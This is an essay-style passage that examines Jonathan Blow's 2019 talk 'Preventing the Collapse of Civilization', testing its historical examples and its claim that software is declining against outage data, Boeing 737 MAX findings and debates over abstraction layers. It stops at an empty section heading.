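# Jonathan Blow's "Preventing the Collapse of Civilization" and the case that software is in decline

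## The 2019 talk and its claim that technology is forgotten

Jonathan Blow is an American video game designer and programmer, best known for two puzzle games, *Braid* (2008) and *The Witness* (2016). Born in 1971, he studied computer science and English at the University of California, Berkeley, left without a degree, and in 1996 co-founded a game company that went under in the dot-com crash. Years of contract work followed. *Braid*, which he paid for himself, made him a millionaire, and he put the money into *The Witness*, which took his studio, Thekla, more than seven years. Both games run on custom engines. (A game engine is the reusable software underneath a video game; many small studios license one, usually Unity or Unreal.)

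Thekla wrote *The Witness* in C++, a programming language that Blow came to dislike because he thought it made the work much harder than it should be. In 2014 he began designing a replacement for game developers under the working name Jai, along with its compiler, the program that turns Jai code into instructions a processor can run. Since 2016 he has developed the language together with a very large puzzle game written in it, *Order of the Sinking Star*, using each to test the other. In *Jonathan Blow talks good design*, an interview from about 2021, he told Devon Zuegel that after seven years of work he still had not released the compiler, because he had seen other languages go public early with messy results. It has since reached a beta release. In 2024 an anniversary edition of *Braid* sold so badly that, by Blow's account, Thekla could not afford to pay any of its staff to work on the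 compiler.

Blow gave "Preventing the Collapse of Civilization" in Moscow in May 2019, at DevGAMM, a conference for game developers. The talk lasts a little under an hour.

### The argument in order

The talk, which volunteers transcribed in Blow's *Transcript of Preventing the collapse of civilization* (2021), begins with the space race. The United States had hardly any space program when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, but twelve years later it put people on the Moon. The American program then declined. The Space Shuttle was expensive and unreliable, crews died on it, and after its retirement American astronauts had to ride on the Russian Soyuz. Blow remembers people shrugging at the decline in the early 2000s. In his telling, the direction changed because Elon Musk, who had no rocket experience, founded a company to do something about it. Blow plays a clip of Musk explaining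 why he did so. Musk says people are mistaken to think technology improves automatically: "It only improves if a lot of people work very hard". He thinks that without this work it will degrade, as when the Egyptians forgot how to build pyramids and the Romans forgot how to build aqueducts.

Blow adds examples of his own: a Roman cup that changes color, a Byzantine flamethrower, a Greek calendar made of gears, a batch of bad computer chips from the 1980s, and the collapse of the Late Bronze Age kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean. He concludes that losing great technical achievements is normal in history and that the present long run of improvement is a privileged exception. He attributes the losses to failures of generational transfer, the passing of working technical knowledge from experienced people to their successors. Transfer takes a lot of effort, and some knowledge is lost almost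 every time. When enough is lost, the technology a society depends on stops working.

Blow then states his thesis, that "software is actually in decline right now". He calls the current decline soft, meaning that software grows steadily more inconvenient. He says a hard decline, bad enough to harm society, could come later, because communications, vehicles and aircraft all depend on code. He argues that software seems to be improving mainly because computers get faster, though he exempts machine learning as a real but local advance. His evidence is a diary of the bugs he ran into over a few days and a rough estimate of how little each programmer now produces. He blames needless complication, much of it in abstraction layers (software that hides the details of what lies beneath it), which leave programmers unable to do the work the layers do for them.

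Blow then returns to collapse, arguing that a society running on systems hardly anyone understands might not survive a big shock, such as climate change, cyberattacks so constant that countries cut each other off the internet, or a Chinese decision to keep all the processors. He therefore thinks programmers should simplify whatever they can, including hardware, operating systems, libraries, applications, and the way people compile, distribute and use programs. He is fairly cheerful about the task because everything is so complicated that improvements are easy to find.

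Blow has a separate argument for listeners who do not believe in any collapse. He says that programmers are grumpy because they spend their days on stupid things, and that a team that decides to put up with a buggy system for the five months until release always finds that release takes two years. Neither this argument nor most of his practical advice depends on the Bronze Age or his other historical examples. He uses those examples to raise the stakes from bad working days to the end of a civilization.

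### Which came first, the loss or the fall

Nobody disputes that people have forgotten how to make things, but history supports Blow's warning to programmers only if some societies fell because they lost knowledge. If a kingdom fell to drought or invasion and its crafts were lost as a result, the example shows the danger of drought or invasion. Blow allows for both orders of events in a single sentence, saying that achievements vanish because the civilization fell or because it had a "soft fall" and failed to pass the knowledge on. He does not sort his examples accordingly, and most of them give his argument little support.

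Musk's examples are the weakest. Egypt's kings stopped building giant pyramids some two thousand years before the end of pharaonic Egypt, but they kept raising enormous temples and obelisks. That looks more like a change of taste and budget than like forgetting. By Blow's own account, the Shuttle stopped flying because it cost too much and killed people, so its end was a decision. SpaceX could hire engineers trained at older aerospace firms, and a year after the talk it was carrying astronauts to orbit.

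The color-changing cup is the Lycurgus Cup, a Roman glass vessel now in the British Museum. It looks green when lit from the front and red when light shines through it. The effect comes from particles of silver and gold far too small to see with an ordinary microscope. Blow is scornful of people who think the Romans discovered it by accident and "made like five of these". He says results that good come only from long iteration, so Rome must have had something like materials science, and that this knowledge was lost when the empire fell.

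*The Lycurgus Cup* (Freestone, Meeks and colleagues, 2007) largely supports the view he mocks. Ian Freestone had helped to identify the metal particles in the late 1980s, and the paper describes the coloring as "far from routine". Only a handful of Roman glasses change color this way, and their recipes vary widely. The cup has about 300 parts per million of silver and 40 of gold, while another vessel, which turns from buff to brown, has 2,270 of silver and 13 of gold. Even the block of glass from which the cup was cut was uneven in color. The glassmakers quite likely did not know that gold was what mattered, and may have been adding metalworkers' waste. Blow is right about the craftsmanship, but it lay in the cutting rather than the glassmaking. The cutter carved the body of King Lycurgus out of a patch that happened to be more violet than the rest, and hollowed out the glass behind the figures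 so that light would pass through evenly.

The dates are also a problem for Blow's argument. Freestone and colleagues find no sign of the technique after the fourth century, and the western empire lasted until late in the fifth, so its fall cannot have ended the technique. European glassmakers were producing gold-red glass fairly routinely from the seventeenth century, so the knowledge did not stay lost "until basically forever", as Blow claims it did. The Romans never had a reliable process to hand down, and their empire did not depend on making color-changing cups.

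The Antikythera mechanism, which sponge divers recovered from a Greek shipwreck at the start of the twentieth century, is better evidence that skills can fade. It is a bronze calculator from the second or first century BC, with at least thirty gears, that tracked the Moon and the cycle of the athletic games and predicted eclipses. Blow rightly argues that nobody builds such a device at the first attempt, so a whole tradition must lie behind it. But he goes too far in saying that we know nothing of that tradition today, because Cicero describes similar devices and credits one to Archimedes. A much simpler geared calendar survives from the Byzantine world of around the sixth century, and the scholar al-Biruni described another around the year 1000. The skill therefore declined over centuries, but a reduced form survived, and no state fell because of the loss.

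Of the ancient cases, Greek fire comes closest to the example Blow needs. Byzantine ships used pressurized tubes to spray a burning liquid, probably based on petroleum, that kept burning on water. They used it against Arab fleets from the 670s, and the emperors guarded the method as a state secret. By 1204, when the Fourth Crusade took Constantinople from the sea, the defenders seem no longer to have had it. The empire had lost a technology it relied on for survival while the state itself still existed, because too few people knew the secret. It is unclear how much the loss mattered, since the empire had also neglected its navy and was divided by fighting over the throne. It may also simply have lost access to the right oil. And few people knew how to make Greek fire because the state deliberately kept it secret, whereas Blow's concern is that few people understand software because it is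 too complicated.

### The chips from Texas Instruments

As a modern example, Blow reads out a story by Bob Colwell, later the chief architect of Intel's main line of processors. Colwell was then at Multiflow, a start-up building a computer whose very long instructions each contained many operations to run at once, and he could not get the machine to work reliably with the chips he was buying. He and a colleague flew to Texas Instruments with a list of parts that seemed faulty. The staff there agreed and added some he had missed. Motorola's and Fairchild's parts were no better. When Colwell asked how a whole industry could fail at the same time, he was told that "old graybeard guys" had designed the first generation of these chips, while new graduates had designed the next and "didn't know to ask" how new packaging would affect inductive spikes.

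The metal leads that connect a chip to the board have some inductance, L. When many outputs switch at once, the current I through the leads changes very fast, which produces a voltage V = L × dI/dt across them. A package with longer leads, or transistors that switch faster, makes this voltage spike larger, and a large enough spike registers as a false signal. An engineer who had dealt with this problem before would have asked about the package, but nobody had told the newcomers that it mattered.

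This is the best example in the talk. Nothing had collapsed, and the older engineers had been there only a few years earlier, yet essential knowledge was not passed on. But the sourcing is thin. According to ACM SIGMICRO's *Oral Histories*, Paul Edwards interviewed Colwell in 2009, and Colwell worked at Multiflow from 1985 to 1990, so he was recalling one unnamed employee's explanation about two decades later. (Blow mistakenly dates the interview to before Colwell's time at Intel.) The industry also recovered. Texas Instruments already had a longer list of faults than its customer did, and the effect, known as ground bounce, is now standard material for circuit board designers. The failed handover caused some bad years for the industry and wasted a lot of other people's time, which supports the idea of a soft decline. The argument for a hard decline needs another step, for which Blow relies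 on the Bronze Age.

### The Late Bronze Age

Around 1200 BC, Egypt, the Hittites of Anatolia, Mycenaean Greece, Babylonia and other states traded with one another across the eastern Mediterranean and the Near East. They needed copper and tin to make bronze, and the copper came from Cyprus and elsewhere, the tin from as far away as Afghanistan. Blow takes his diagrams of this network from a lecture by the archaeologist Eric Cline. Blow says that within about a century none of these civilizations were left and many of their cities had burned. He says that their languages and cultures did not survive, that nobody could translate the writing, and that "we still can't translate a lot of them".

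Much of this is wrong. The Hittite empire did disappear, and the Mycenaean palaces and the rich Syrian port of Ugarit burned. But Egypt fought off its attackers and survived, though it was poorer and lost its possessions in the Levant. Assyria shrank, recovered, and by the ninth century BC was building the largest empire the region had yet seen. Babylon also survived. Cline's later book, *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), compares how these societies fared. In his account, the Phoenicians and Cypriots did best and even gained from the disorder, the Phoenicians by trading and spreading their alphabet and the Cypriots by turning to iron. The Assyrians and Babylonians adapted, Egypt got by, and the Hittite state and the Mycenaean palace system did not survive.

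"A lot" is an exaggeration when it comes to the languages, because scholars can read most of what matters. They deciphered Egyptian and Akkadian, the diplomatic language of the period, in the nineteenth century. Bedřich Hrozný worked out Hittite in 1915, and scholars deciphered Ugaritic within a year or two of the discovery of the first tablets in 1929. In 1952 Michael Ventris showed that Linear B, the script of the Mycenaean palaces, was an early form of Greek. Linear A, from Crete, and the script of Bronze Age Cyprus are still undeciphered.

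Blow draws two arguments from the period. The first is that a collapse that takes a hundred years may be invisible to the people living through it, because a couple more cities burn every twenty years and people go on thinking that things are basically fine. This is psychologically plausible, but nobody can use it to tell whether they are living through a collapse, since people in a society that is doing well would also think that things are fine.

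Blow also argues that a skill is fragile when few people have it. Only a small trained elite could read and write, he says, so writing did not outlast the disruption, and knowledge of what happens inside a processor is fragile today because almost nobody has it. The Greek case partly supports him. Linear B was a bookkeeping script for palace clerks, and writing disappeared for about four centuries after the palaces fell. But Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia also left writing to a small class of scribes, and it survived there because the institutions that trained and fed them survived. Having few experts is a risk once something else has broken the institution that employs them. Nothing suggests that a shortage of scribes brought down the palaces. Blow himself lists drought, floods and war as likely causes, and he calls the states "flourishing" just before the end. He also says, mistakenly, that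 bronze-making did not survive; smiths continued to cast bronze throughout the Iron Age.

Blow has since tried to close this gap. Talking to Zuegel, he describes collapsing societies as already "past their glory days" when the drought or the invader arrives, and therefore unable to respond. His warning depends on decline coming before the shock, but he offers no evidence that Hittite or Mycenaean skills were declining before the trouble began. The history of the Bronze Age does support a more modest conclusion that is still relevant to programmers. States that depended on distant suppliers were badly exposed when trade failed, and a skill that exists only within a single institution can die with it.

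### Who passed it on, and who objected

On 18 May 2019, Blow tweeted about an English-only upload of the talk with repaired sound. *Jonathan Blow* (2019), a blog post from that June, quotes the tweet with approval. DevGAMM published its own recording on 10 July, and its page for Blow's *Preventing the Collapse of Civilization* (2019) later showed 268,511 views. The newsletter *summing up 112* reprinted the passage that states the talk's thesis. The warmest praise came from Nanoglyph's *Preventing the Collapse of Civilization* (2019), a software newsletter. Its author had already called the talk the most important one for the future of software engineering, "period", and had since attended a similar talk by Blow at his own employer's internal conference.

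People drew different lessons from the talk. Nanoglyph took up its point that every added layer of abstraction has drawbacks. *Jonathan Blow's 'Preventing the Collapse of Civilization'* (2019) applied the talk's point about generations to Apple, which was replacing the technologies underneath macOS with newer ones that current developers preferred. Jason Rohrer, whose online game *One Hour One Life* has players raise children and build up a civilization, recommended the talk in the game's forum thread *Preventing the collapse of civilization* (2019), saying it was about the same thing as his game. Players were soon designing rules under which unused skills would decay from one generation to the next. By 2022, after the pandemic had broken supply chains and war had come to Ukraine, the talk's title could be taken more literally, and *preventing the collapse of civilization* (2022) read it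 that way.

Many people admired the talk without endorsing its prediction of collapse. Shamus Young (2020) called it "a fantastic talk" in *Diecast #289*, a games podcast, but did not share all of its dire predictions. *Software complexity and potential solutions* names it as one of two talks that especially influenced its author, a programmer, and then notes that his other hero, John Carmack, who wrote much of *Doom*, thinks software is generally in pretty good shape.

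The sharper objections came from other programmers. One, on Rohrer's forum, denied that this was everyone's problem, because specialists can look after the low-level work. In Future of Coding's *Here's Jonathan Blow's take on everything turning into a distributed system*, members of an online community for people who want to rethink programming similarly asked whether everybody needs to know what a processor is doing. One doubted the comparison with Bronze Age literacy and thought that knowing the processor was more like knowing how to set type, which most writers have never needed to do. Another conceded that a small group might be enough if it was dense enough to train its successors, but worried that it would slowly lose its status and funding without anyone in charge noticing. That version of the fear is a good deal easier to defend than Blow's. In a second Future of Coding thread, *Jonathan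 Blow's talk, "Preventing the Collapse of Civilization"*, members asked how anyone would measure complexity or tell simplification apart from more abstraction, and Blow's only answer in the talk is taste.

Blow has continued to make this argument. It was a listed topic for a long podcast interview in January 2020, On the Metal's *Jonathan Blow* (2020), and by the time he spoke to Zuegel he had a new example. Someone had told him in an online argument that people smarter than either of them had built the web browser. He found this frightening because it treats software like the pyramids, as something earlier generations built and nobody now may touch. "That's a civilization in decline", he said. His remedy had also become more concrete. When he returned to a piece of his own compiler a month or two after writing it, he would fail to understand it and ask what hope anyone else had. He would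 then rewrite it, and by about the fifth rewrite it was usually simpler and faster, and a successor could follow it.

The bluntest critic in the Future of Coding thread thought the premise that software is getting worse was false, and said that his Windows 7 machine had not crashed once in five years. He did not address the talk's discussion of the Bronze Age.

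## The evidence that software is getting worse

Blow expected most of his audience to think software was flourishing. He did not measure its decline over time, but other people have measured some of what he complains about.

### A few days of bugs

Before the talk, Blow took a screenshot whenever a program did something plainly wrong, and within a few days he had about a dozen examples. His text editor, Emacs, reloaded changed files too early and cut them in half. Gmail squeezed his reply into a column three characters wide. Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming tool, sometimes gave an error when he entered a line of text to be saved. The Steam game store showed a black window. The Russian visa site rejected his phone number and then every correction, until he cleared his cookies and started again. In his hotel room, switching the air conditioning on or off occasionally made the phone ring.

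Blow's diary shows that faults are common and that even an expert runs into them all day. To show decline, he would need a similar diary from 1999 or 1989, and nobody seems to have kept one. He clearly says that something "used to work fine" only in the Emacs entry. The Gmail entry is evidence against decline, since he says its bugs are the ones that frustrated everybody in Microsoft Word in the 1990s. He also uses far more software than he would have in the 1990s, when people applied for visas on paper and hotel air conditioners had knobs, so he could run into more bugs in a day even if each program had fewer.

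Examples from the 1990s suggest that software was unreliable then too. Windows 95 and 98 could hang after running for 49.7 days, because they counted the milliseconds since startup in a 32-bit number, which overflows at 2³². The bug became public only in 1999, presumably because hardly anyone had kept Windows running that long. When Windows 98 crashed on stage beside Bill Gates in 1998, the audience laughed and clapped, although Blow says people did not use to shrug off software failures.

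In July 2026, a developer in Warsaw published *Nothing Works and Everyone Is Euphoric* (ptrchm, 2026), which lists software problems much as Blow did. He describes a chat program that opened late and took keyboard focus, so a command meant for another window went to his whole team. After an update, his car's display began rebooting during drives. He is sure that software is getting worse, but he attributes nostalgia for a stable past mostly to selective memory.

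### Five nines

In the 1990s and 2000s, sellers of computer systems often promised "five nines", meaning that a system would work 99.999% of the time. *Resilience Design Patterns* (2016) gives the permitted downtime as 5 minutes and 15.4 seconds a year. Blow thinks people stopped using the phrase partly because the number of nines was falling. During the week or so he spent on the talk, his sleeping laptop rebooted itself twice and killed his programs. Three nines (99.9%) allow about 10 minutes of downtime a week, which two five-minute reboots would use up. He adds, correctly, that nothing running on the laptop can be more reliable than the laptop. The availabilities multiply, so a program that works 99.9% of the time, on a machine that does the same, is usable about 99.8% of the time.

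Availability is an odd measure of what annoyed Blow, though. He was asleep during at least one of the reboots, and he would have lost his open programs even if the reboot had taken only a second. The multiplication also applies only when everything depends on one machine. If either of two machines can do a job, each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, then in theory both are down for only 0.001 × 0.001 of the time. That is six nines of availability, or about half a minute of downtime a year.

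The phrase "five nines" remained in use. When Blow spoke, Google and Amazon were both offering contracts that promised 99.999% availability for certain databases copied across several regions. The phrase had always been used for telephone exchanges and servers, whose buyers could demand that level of reliability, and seldom for laptops.

Even the telephone network seems to have missed the target. Donelan (1996), in *On another topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, cited an industry report that about 30,000 American customers a day lost service, for around five hours each. Spread over some 160 million lines, that is about 20 minutes of downtime per line per year, or 99.996% availability. But the network also provides some good evidence for Blow, which he does not use, that at least one industry knew how to write robust programs. Kuhn (1997), at the US National Institute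 of Standards and Technology, found that software errors caused only 2% of the network's downtime, less than any other cause except vandalism. He had not expected this of a network that relied so heavily on software.

Early cloud services were much worse than the phones. *soCloud*, a 2014 paper on spreading applications across several providers, reports that thirteen well-known services averaged 7.5 hours of downtime a year, or about 99.9% availability. Big failures still happen. In October 2025 Amazon's cloud had trouble starting new virtual machines in its Northern Virginia region for about 14 hours, according to a timeline shown at the IETF, which sets internet standards. That alone would bring a year's availability down to 99.84%.

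The figures that cover a longer period mostly show improvement. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) compares recent web services with an older archive of computer failures. The typical time between failures was ten times longer for the web services according to users' reports, and a hundred times longer according to operators' reports, though the typical failure took no less time to fix. The comparison is loose because the older archive covers mainly hardware and workstations. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that 74% of data center operators surveyed in 2020 had suffered an outage with some impact in the previous three years, compared with 50% in 2025. The share of outages that were serious stayed at about one in ten. The most common cause is the power supply, so the survey is better evidence about data center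 buildings than about software.

One result in the survey does fit Blow's fears. Among operators whose software or computer systems had caused major outages, 53% named software faults as a common cause and 51% named configuration mistakes, which used to rank first. But only 74 people answered that question, so the gap is only one or two people.

### The outages of November 2026

Spare machines help only if they do not all fail for the same reason. On 12 November 2026 Microsoft 365, the company's email and office service, failed around the world. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that email was down for almost 24 hours. A bug in a July update caused the outage. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that parts of a Windows process got stuck competing for the same lock, which used up a server's processor and memory.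 Microsoft missed the bug because its load tests focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the problem is worse on newer machines with more cores.

The bug caused no problems for three months. Then a shift of traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting program, coincided with the North American peak while nearly 14% of server capacity was out of use. Microsoft (2026) concluded that its servers would normally have handled this combination. But whenever a server froze, its traffic moved to another server with the same bug, and within two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

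The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off anywhere in the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop since September 2001. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports what the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress. Technicians in El Dorado, Arkansas, had tried and failed to install a router in October. On 13 November one of them forced the installation through despite a faulty fiber optic line. The router flooded the network with messages, and radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude traffic. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

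Within days, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and an internal update took down some of Apple's services. The National Security Agency lost a classified network during maintenance. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government saw "zero" sign of an attack or of a link between the outages, and that Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its own outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the agency's outage on urgent patching of holes that AI had helped find in PHP, a language that many websites run on. Some patched systems did not come back up. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) calls the absence of an attacker "the scary part".

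All of this fits Blow's argument, and the grounded flights come close to what he means by a hard decline. But one bad week is not evidence of a trend, and Donnellan and colleagues already expected 10 to 20 serious or severe public outages a year. The way the Microsoft servers failed is not new either. In January 1990, during the heyday of five nines, AT&T's long-distance telephone network broke down for nine hours because of a bug in an update that was a few weeks old. When a switch in New York failed and recovered, the messages it sent crashed neighboring switches, and their recoveries crashed others.

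### Faster computers, slower programs

Blow answers the objection that software can do much more now by saying that it has been "free riding" on faster hardware. Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who created the language Pascal, made a similar complaint in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995). He recalled text editors that needed 8,000 bytes of memory and said their successors needed a hundred times as much without being any faster. He credited his colleague Martin Reiser with the rule, now called Wirth's law, that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. Wirth wrote this in the middle of the period that Blow remembers as better, so either the decline is older than Blow suggests or experienced programmers always think software is getting worse.

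The complaint holds up well for everyday responsiveness. In 2017 the programmer Dan Luu used high-speed cameras to time how long computers took to show a character after a key press. An Apple IIe from 1983 took about 30 milliseconds, and a new Windows desktop took about 170. Keyboards and screens account for some of the delay, and an expensive gaming monitor brought one modern machine down to 50. But software alone made the difference when Luu tested the same 2002 iMac with two operating systems, and it took 70 milliseconds with Mac OS 9 and 120 with the newer Mac OS X.

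OS X was slower on that iMac but more stable. One misbehaving program could bring down the whole computer in Mac OS 9, but usually not in OS X, so OS X was the better system by the standard of Blow's bug diary.

Blow also makes a stronger claim, that software technology itself has hardly improved outside small areas such as machine learning. Programs that do hard calculations are evidence against this. In 2010 the US President's science advisers cited an example from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution roughly 1,000 times, and better algorithms sped it up roughly 43,000 times. Blow could reply, as he does about machine learning, that such code is a tiny part of what people run, but the amount of code doesn't determine its value, and airlines,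 factories and power grids depend on these calculations.

### Dividing features by engineers

Blow also says that each programmer's productivity seems to him to be "approaching zero". To get a feel for this, he suggests dividing how much Twitter or Facebook changes each year by the thousands of engineers who work there.

The division counts only what users can see. Much of the work at such a company goes into serving more people, keeping out attackers and spam, obeying privacy laws, running data centers and replacing old code before it fails. The advertising system is nearly invisible to users but brings in almost all of the revenue. Facebook took in about $1.6 million per employee in 2018, which is hard to reconcile with output near zero. Blow might reasonably answer that revenue measures the market niche and not the technology, but visible features are no better a measure. He also gives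 no earlier figure, so the division could not show a decline even if it counted the right things.

Blow relies for the past on a story from Ken Thompson, who wrote the first version of Unix at Bell Labs in 1969. In the clip Blow plays, Thompson recalls realizing that he was three weeks from an operating system. While his wife and baby were visiting her parents in California, he spent a week each on an editor, an assembler (which turns written instructions into machine code) and a kernel, the core of the system. His interviewer, Brian Kernighan, jokes that programmers are less productive these days, and Blow says this is not really funny.

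Thompson's three weeks of work built on years spent on Multics, a much larger operating system, and on a file system he had already written for the same small computer. The result had no networking, no graphics and no memory protection between programs. It could not handle a path such as "folder/file", and the pipes and the C language that made Unix famous came later. It was still brilliant work by one of the best programmers alive, so it is a poor baseline for the average engineer at Facebook. People can also still do this kind of work. When Blow gave his talk in Moscow, the Swedish programmer Andreas Kling was building an operating system called SerenityOS, mostly alone. Within about a year of starting, he had a graphical desktop, networking and the beginnings of a web browser.

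Twitter later became a rough test, after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and up to 75% of its staff lost their jobs. Talluri and colleagues counted Twitter's failures using a website where people report outages. They found 23 in the year before the sale and 13 in the year after, and the number of individual complaints fell from 1,084 to 199. Twitter also lost some users, but not nearly enough to explain the drop. Talluri and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it covers only outages, not smaller bugs or problems with moderation or advertising.

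The result suggests that Twitter had far more people than it needed to keep the site running, which supports Blow. But it also shows the problem with his dividing output by the number of engineers. If three quarters of the engineers leave and the product changes at the same pace, output per engineer quadruples even though nobody has become better at programming. The result also counts against his fear that complicated systems fail once the people who understand them have gone, at least over a single year. One warning sign came in March 2023, when a botched change broke links across the site. The newsletter Platformer reported that only one reliability engineer had been working on the project.

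### The Boeing 737 MAX

Blow spends one sentence on his most serious example, the claim that airplanes now kill hundreds of people because of "bad software and bad software only". He does not name the aircraft, but he must mean the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of them had crashed in the seven months before the talk, killing 346 people.

Software pushed both aircraft toward the ground. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a program called MCAS that tilted the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. When that sensor wrongly reported a steep climb, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

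Indonesia's investigators published their final report on the first crash in October 2019, after the talk, and listed nine contributing factors. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react faster than they did, and it had left MCAS out of their manual. A repair shop in Florida had probably misaligned the faulty sensor, and the airline's mechanics had failed to catch it. The crew coordinated poorly during the emergency. In 2020 a US House committee also blamed concealment by Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA.

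The Boeing 737 MAX had many problems besides coding mistakes. MCAS, its automated flight-control software, largely did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was dangerous. An ordinary software mistake also meant that the warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed was inactive on most of the aircraft, and much of the eventual repair was new code. The case supports Blow's point that lives depend on software, but it is weak evidence that programmers have forgotten how to write it. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen a long way since the 1980s, while airliners have come to rely on far more code.

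### Whether anyone would pay for better

When Blow complains about bugs, other programmers often tell him that they could fix them but the market won't pay for it. ptrchm makes much the same argument, and clearly doubts that any product manager would announce three months of nothing but bug fixes. Blow grants that this is partly true, but asks why anyone should believe that programmers could fix the bugs when their industry has not produced robust software for decades. He suspects that the knowledge is gone because nobody passed it on.

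Software can be very reliable when somebody pays for it to be. The Space Shuttle, which Blow uses as an example of decline, ran on some of the most reliable software ever written. The journalist Charles Fishman reported in 1996 that the last eleven versions, each about 420,000 lines long, had contained 17 errors in total. NASA paid about $35 million a year for this, or about $83 per line, and few buyers of a photo app would pay for that level of reliability.

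Microsoft is a closer test, because it had been shipping buggy software to ordinary customers for years. Early in 2002, after a run of attacks, Bill Gates told the staff to put security ahead of new features. The company stopped most work on Windows for about two months and had roughly 8,500 people take training and review old code. By Microsoft's own count, the next server version had far fewer serious security holes in its first year than its predecessor. The programmers had needed teaching, as Blow would expect, but they learned in weeks rather than a generation.

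## How abstraction and complexity are said to erode skill

Microsoft's programmers learned quickly once somebody taught them. Blow thinks the way most programmers now work leaves them with less and less to teach.

### The price of each layer

Blow describes the history of programming as a series of steps away from the machine. Programmers once wrote machine language, the numbers a processor executes directly. They moved on to assembly language, which gives the instructions names, then to Fortran, C and C++, and later to C#, Haskell and JavaScript. Each step added an abstraction layer and saved effort, because programmers no longer had to think about individual instructions. Blow accepts the early steps and says writing everything in assembly today would be a waste of time.

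Blow complains that people count only the effort abstraction saves. Programmers who stop writing assembly soon can't write it, which he calls a loss of capability. Those who work only in high-level languages may not know where their variables sit in memory or even roughly how big they are, and managing memory themselves starts to look frightening. Using each new layer can be smart and still leave a programmer less capable, and Blow says that "somewhere through this chain, it becomes wrong".

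Blow doesn't say where abstraction stops being useful. His only test is whether the higher layers have made programmers more productive, and roughly dividing features by engineers can't show that. Some of the fear of pointers he mocks is also reasonable. A pointer is a number that tells a program where something is in memory, and a wrong one can let an attacker read or overwrite data. Three months before the talk, a Microsoft engineer reported that about 70% of the security holes the company fixed each year came from memory mistakes. The programmers who made those mistakes were working close to the machine, as Blow wants more people to do.

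A safer language doesn't have to hide how the machine works either. Jonathan Blow's "Preventing the Collapse of Civilization" called Apple's turn to its new language, Swift, dangerous when all the major operating systems were written in C or languages that extend it. But since 2022 the Linux kernel has accepted code in Rust, which prevents most memory mistakes and still lets programmers control how their data is arranged in memory.

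### "You can't just"

Blow is harsher about layers that he thinks save no effort. He collects examples under the phrase "you can't just". You can't just copy a program to another computer and run it, because it needs an installer or a container (a bundle of the program and everything it depends on). You can't just draw a pixel on the screen, because that takes a long series of steps. On some platforms you can't just run a program, because its maker must first get it digitally signed.

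He blames the makers of operating systems for the incompatibilities between platforms. In 2019 a Windows PC, a Mac, an Xbox and a PlayStation 4 all had compatible processors, so the same machine code would have done the same thing on each. His best example is the shader, a small program that runs on the graphics chip and does work such as calculating the color of each pixel. The same computer needs shaders in Apple's language when it runs macOS and in Microsoft's when it runs Windows. Developers must write each shader several times or use automatic translators, which have bugs of their own. In 2024 Microsoft took a step toward compatibility by announcing that it would adopt the compiled shader format of Vulkan, a rival graphics system.

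Blow is less convincing when he says that containers only get programmers back to the 1960s. Early in that decade, computers from different makers, and often from the same maker, could not run each other's programs. In 1964, IBM announced a range of machines that could all run the same programs, and made this a selling point. Compatibility also broke after the talk, when Apple began moving Macs to its own chips in 2020. Most old programs kept working because Apple supplied a layer that translated them.

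Kartik Agaram, who started one of the Future of Coding discussions of the talk, made a stronger version of the complaint. He didn't know whether everyone must program close to the machine, but he worried that it was becoming impossible for anyone to do so. On the BBC Micro, a British home computer of the 1980s, one typed command drew a line on the screen, while a modern phone is mostly for consuming media. Teachers at Cambridge University had noticed the effect years earlier, when computer science applicants began arriving with much less programming experience than those of the 1990s. Some of them designed the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer for children to experiment with. It went on sale in 2012 and has sold more than 60 million units, many of them to industry.

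### Two questions and 500 lines

Blow ran into needless complexity while writing the compiler for Jai, his own attempt at simpler tools. On Windows, a compiler has to find two sets of files on the user's machine, the Windows development kit and the C runtime library, and different versions of Microsoft's tools put them in different places. Microsoft offers a program called vswhere to help, and Blow counted more than 7,000 lines of code in its 70 files. He wrote his own version in about 500 lines and was still disgusted, because he thought finding two locations should take two lines.

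Blow's "multiplier of 250" compares the length of his own version with the ideal (500 divided by 2), so it measures how much extra code Windows forced on him. Microsoft's program is 14 times as long as his and 3,500 times as long as the ideal.

Vswhere does have features that Blow didn't ask for. It can list different versions of Visual Studio installed side by side, filter them by version or component, and print the results in several formats. But it doesn't find the Windows development kit. V is another programming language, and in a code change titled *MSVC*, V's developers replaced a finder they called "mscrazy", which used Blow's function, with vswhere. They still had to write code that looks up the kit in the Windows registry. Another programmer preferred Blow's approach and translated it into Rust. The translation's documentation, *thound 0.1.0*, reprints Blow's comment that "I would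 quit" if programming were like this all the time.

This is good evidence of needless complexity but not of lost skill. Blow knew how to solve the problem, and he packaged his solution so that other people wouldn't have to solve it themselves. In his comments, he tells them to call two functions and not worry about the rest, which makes his file an abstraction layer too. Its advantage over vswhere is that a programmer can read it all in an afternoon when something breaks.

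### Editors, languages and servers

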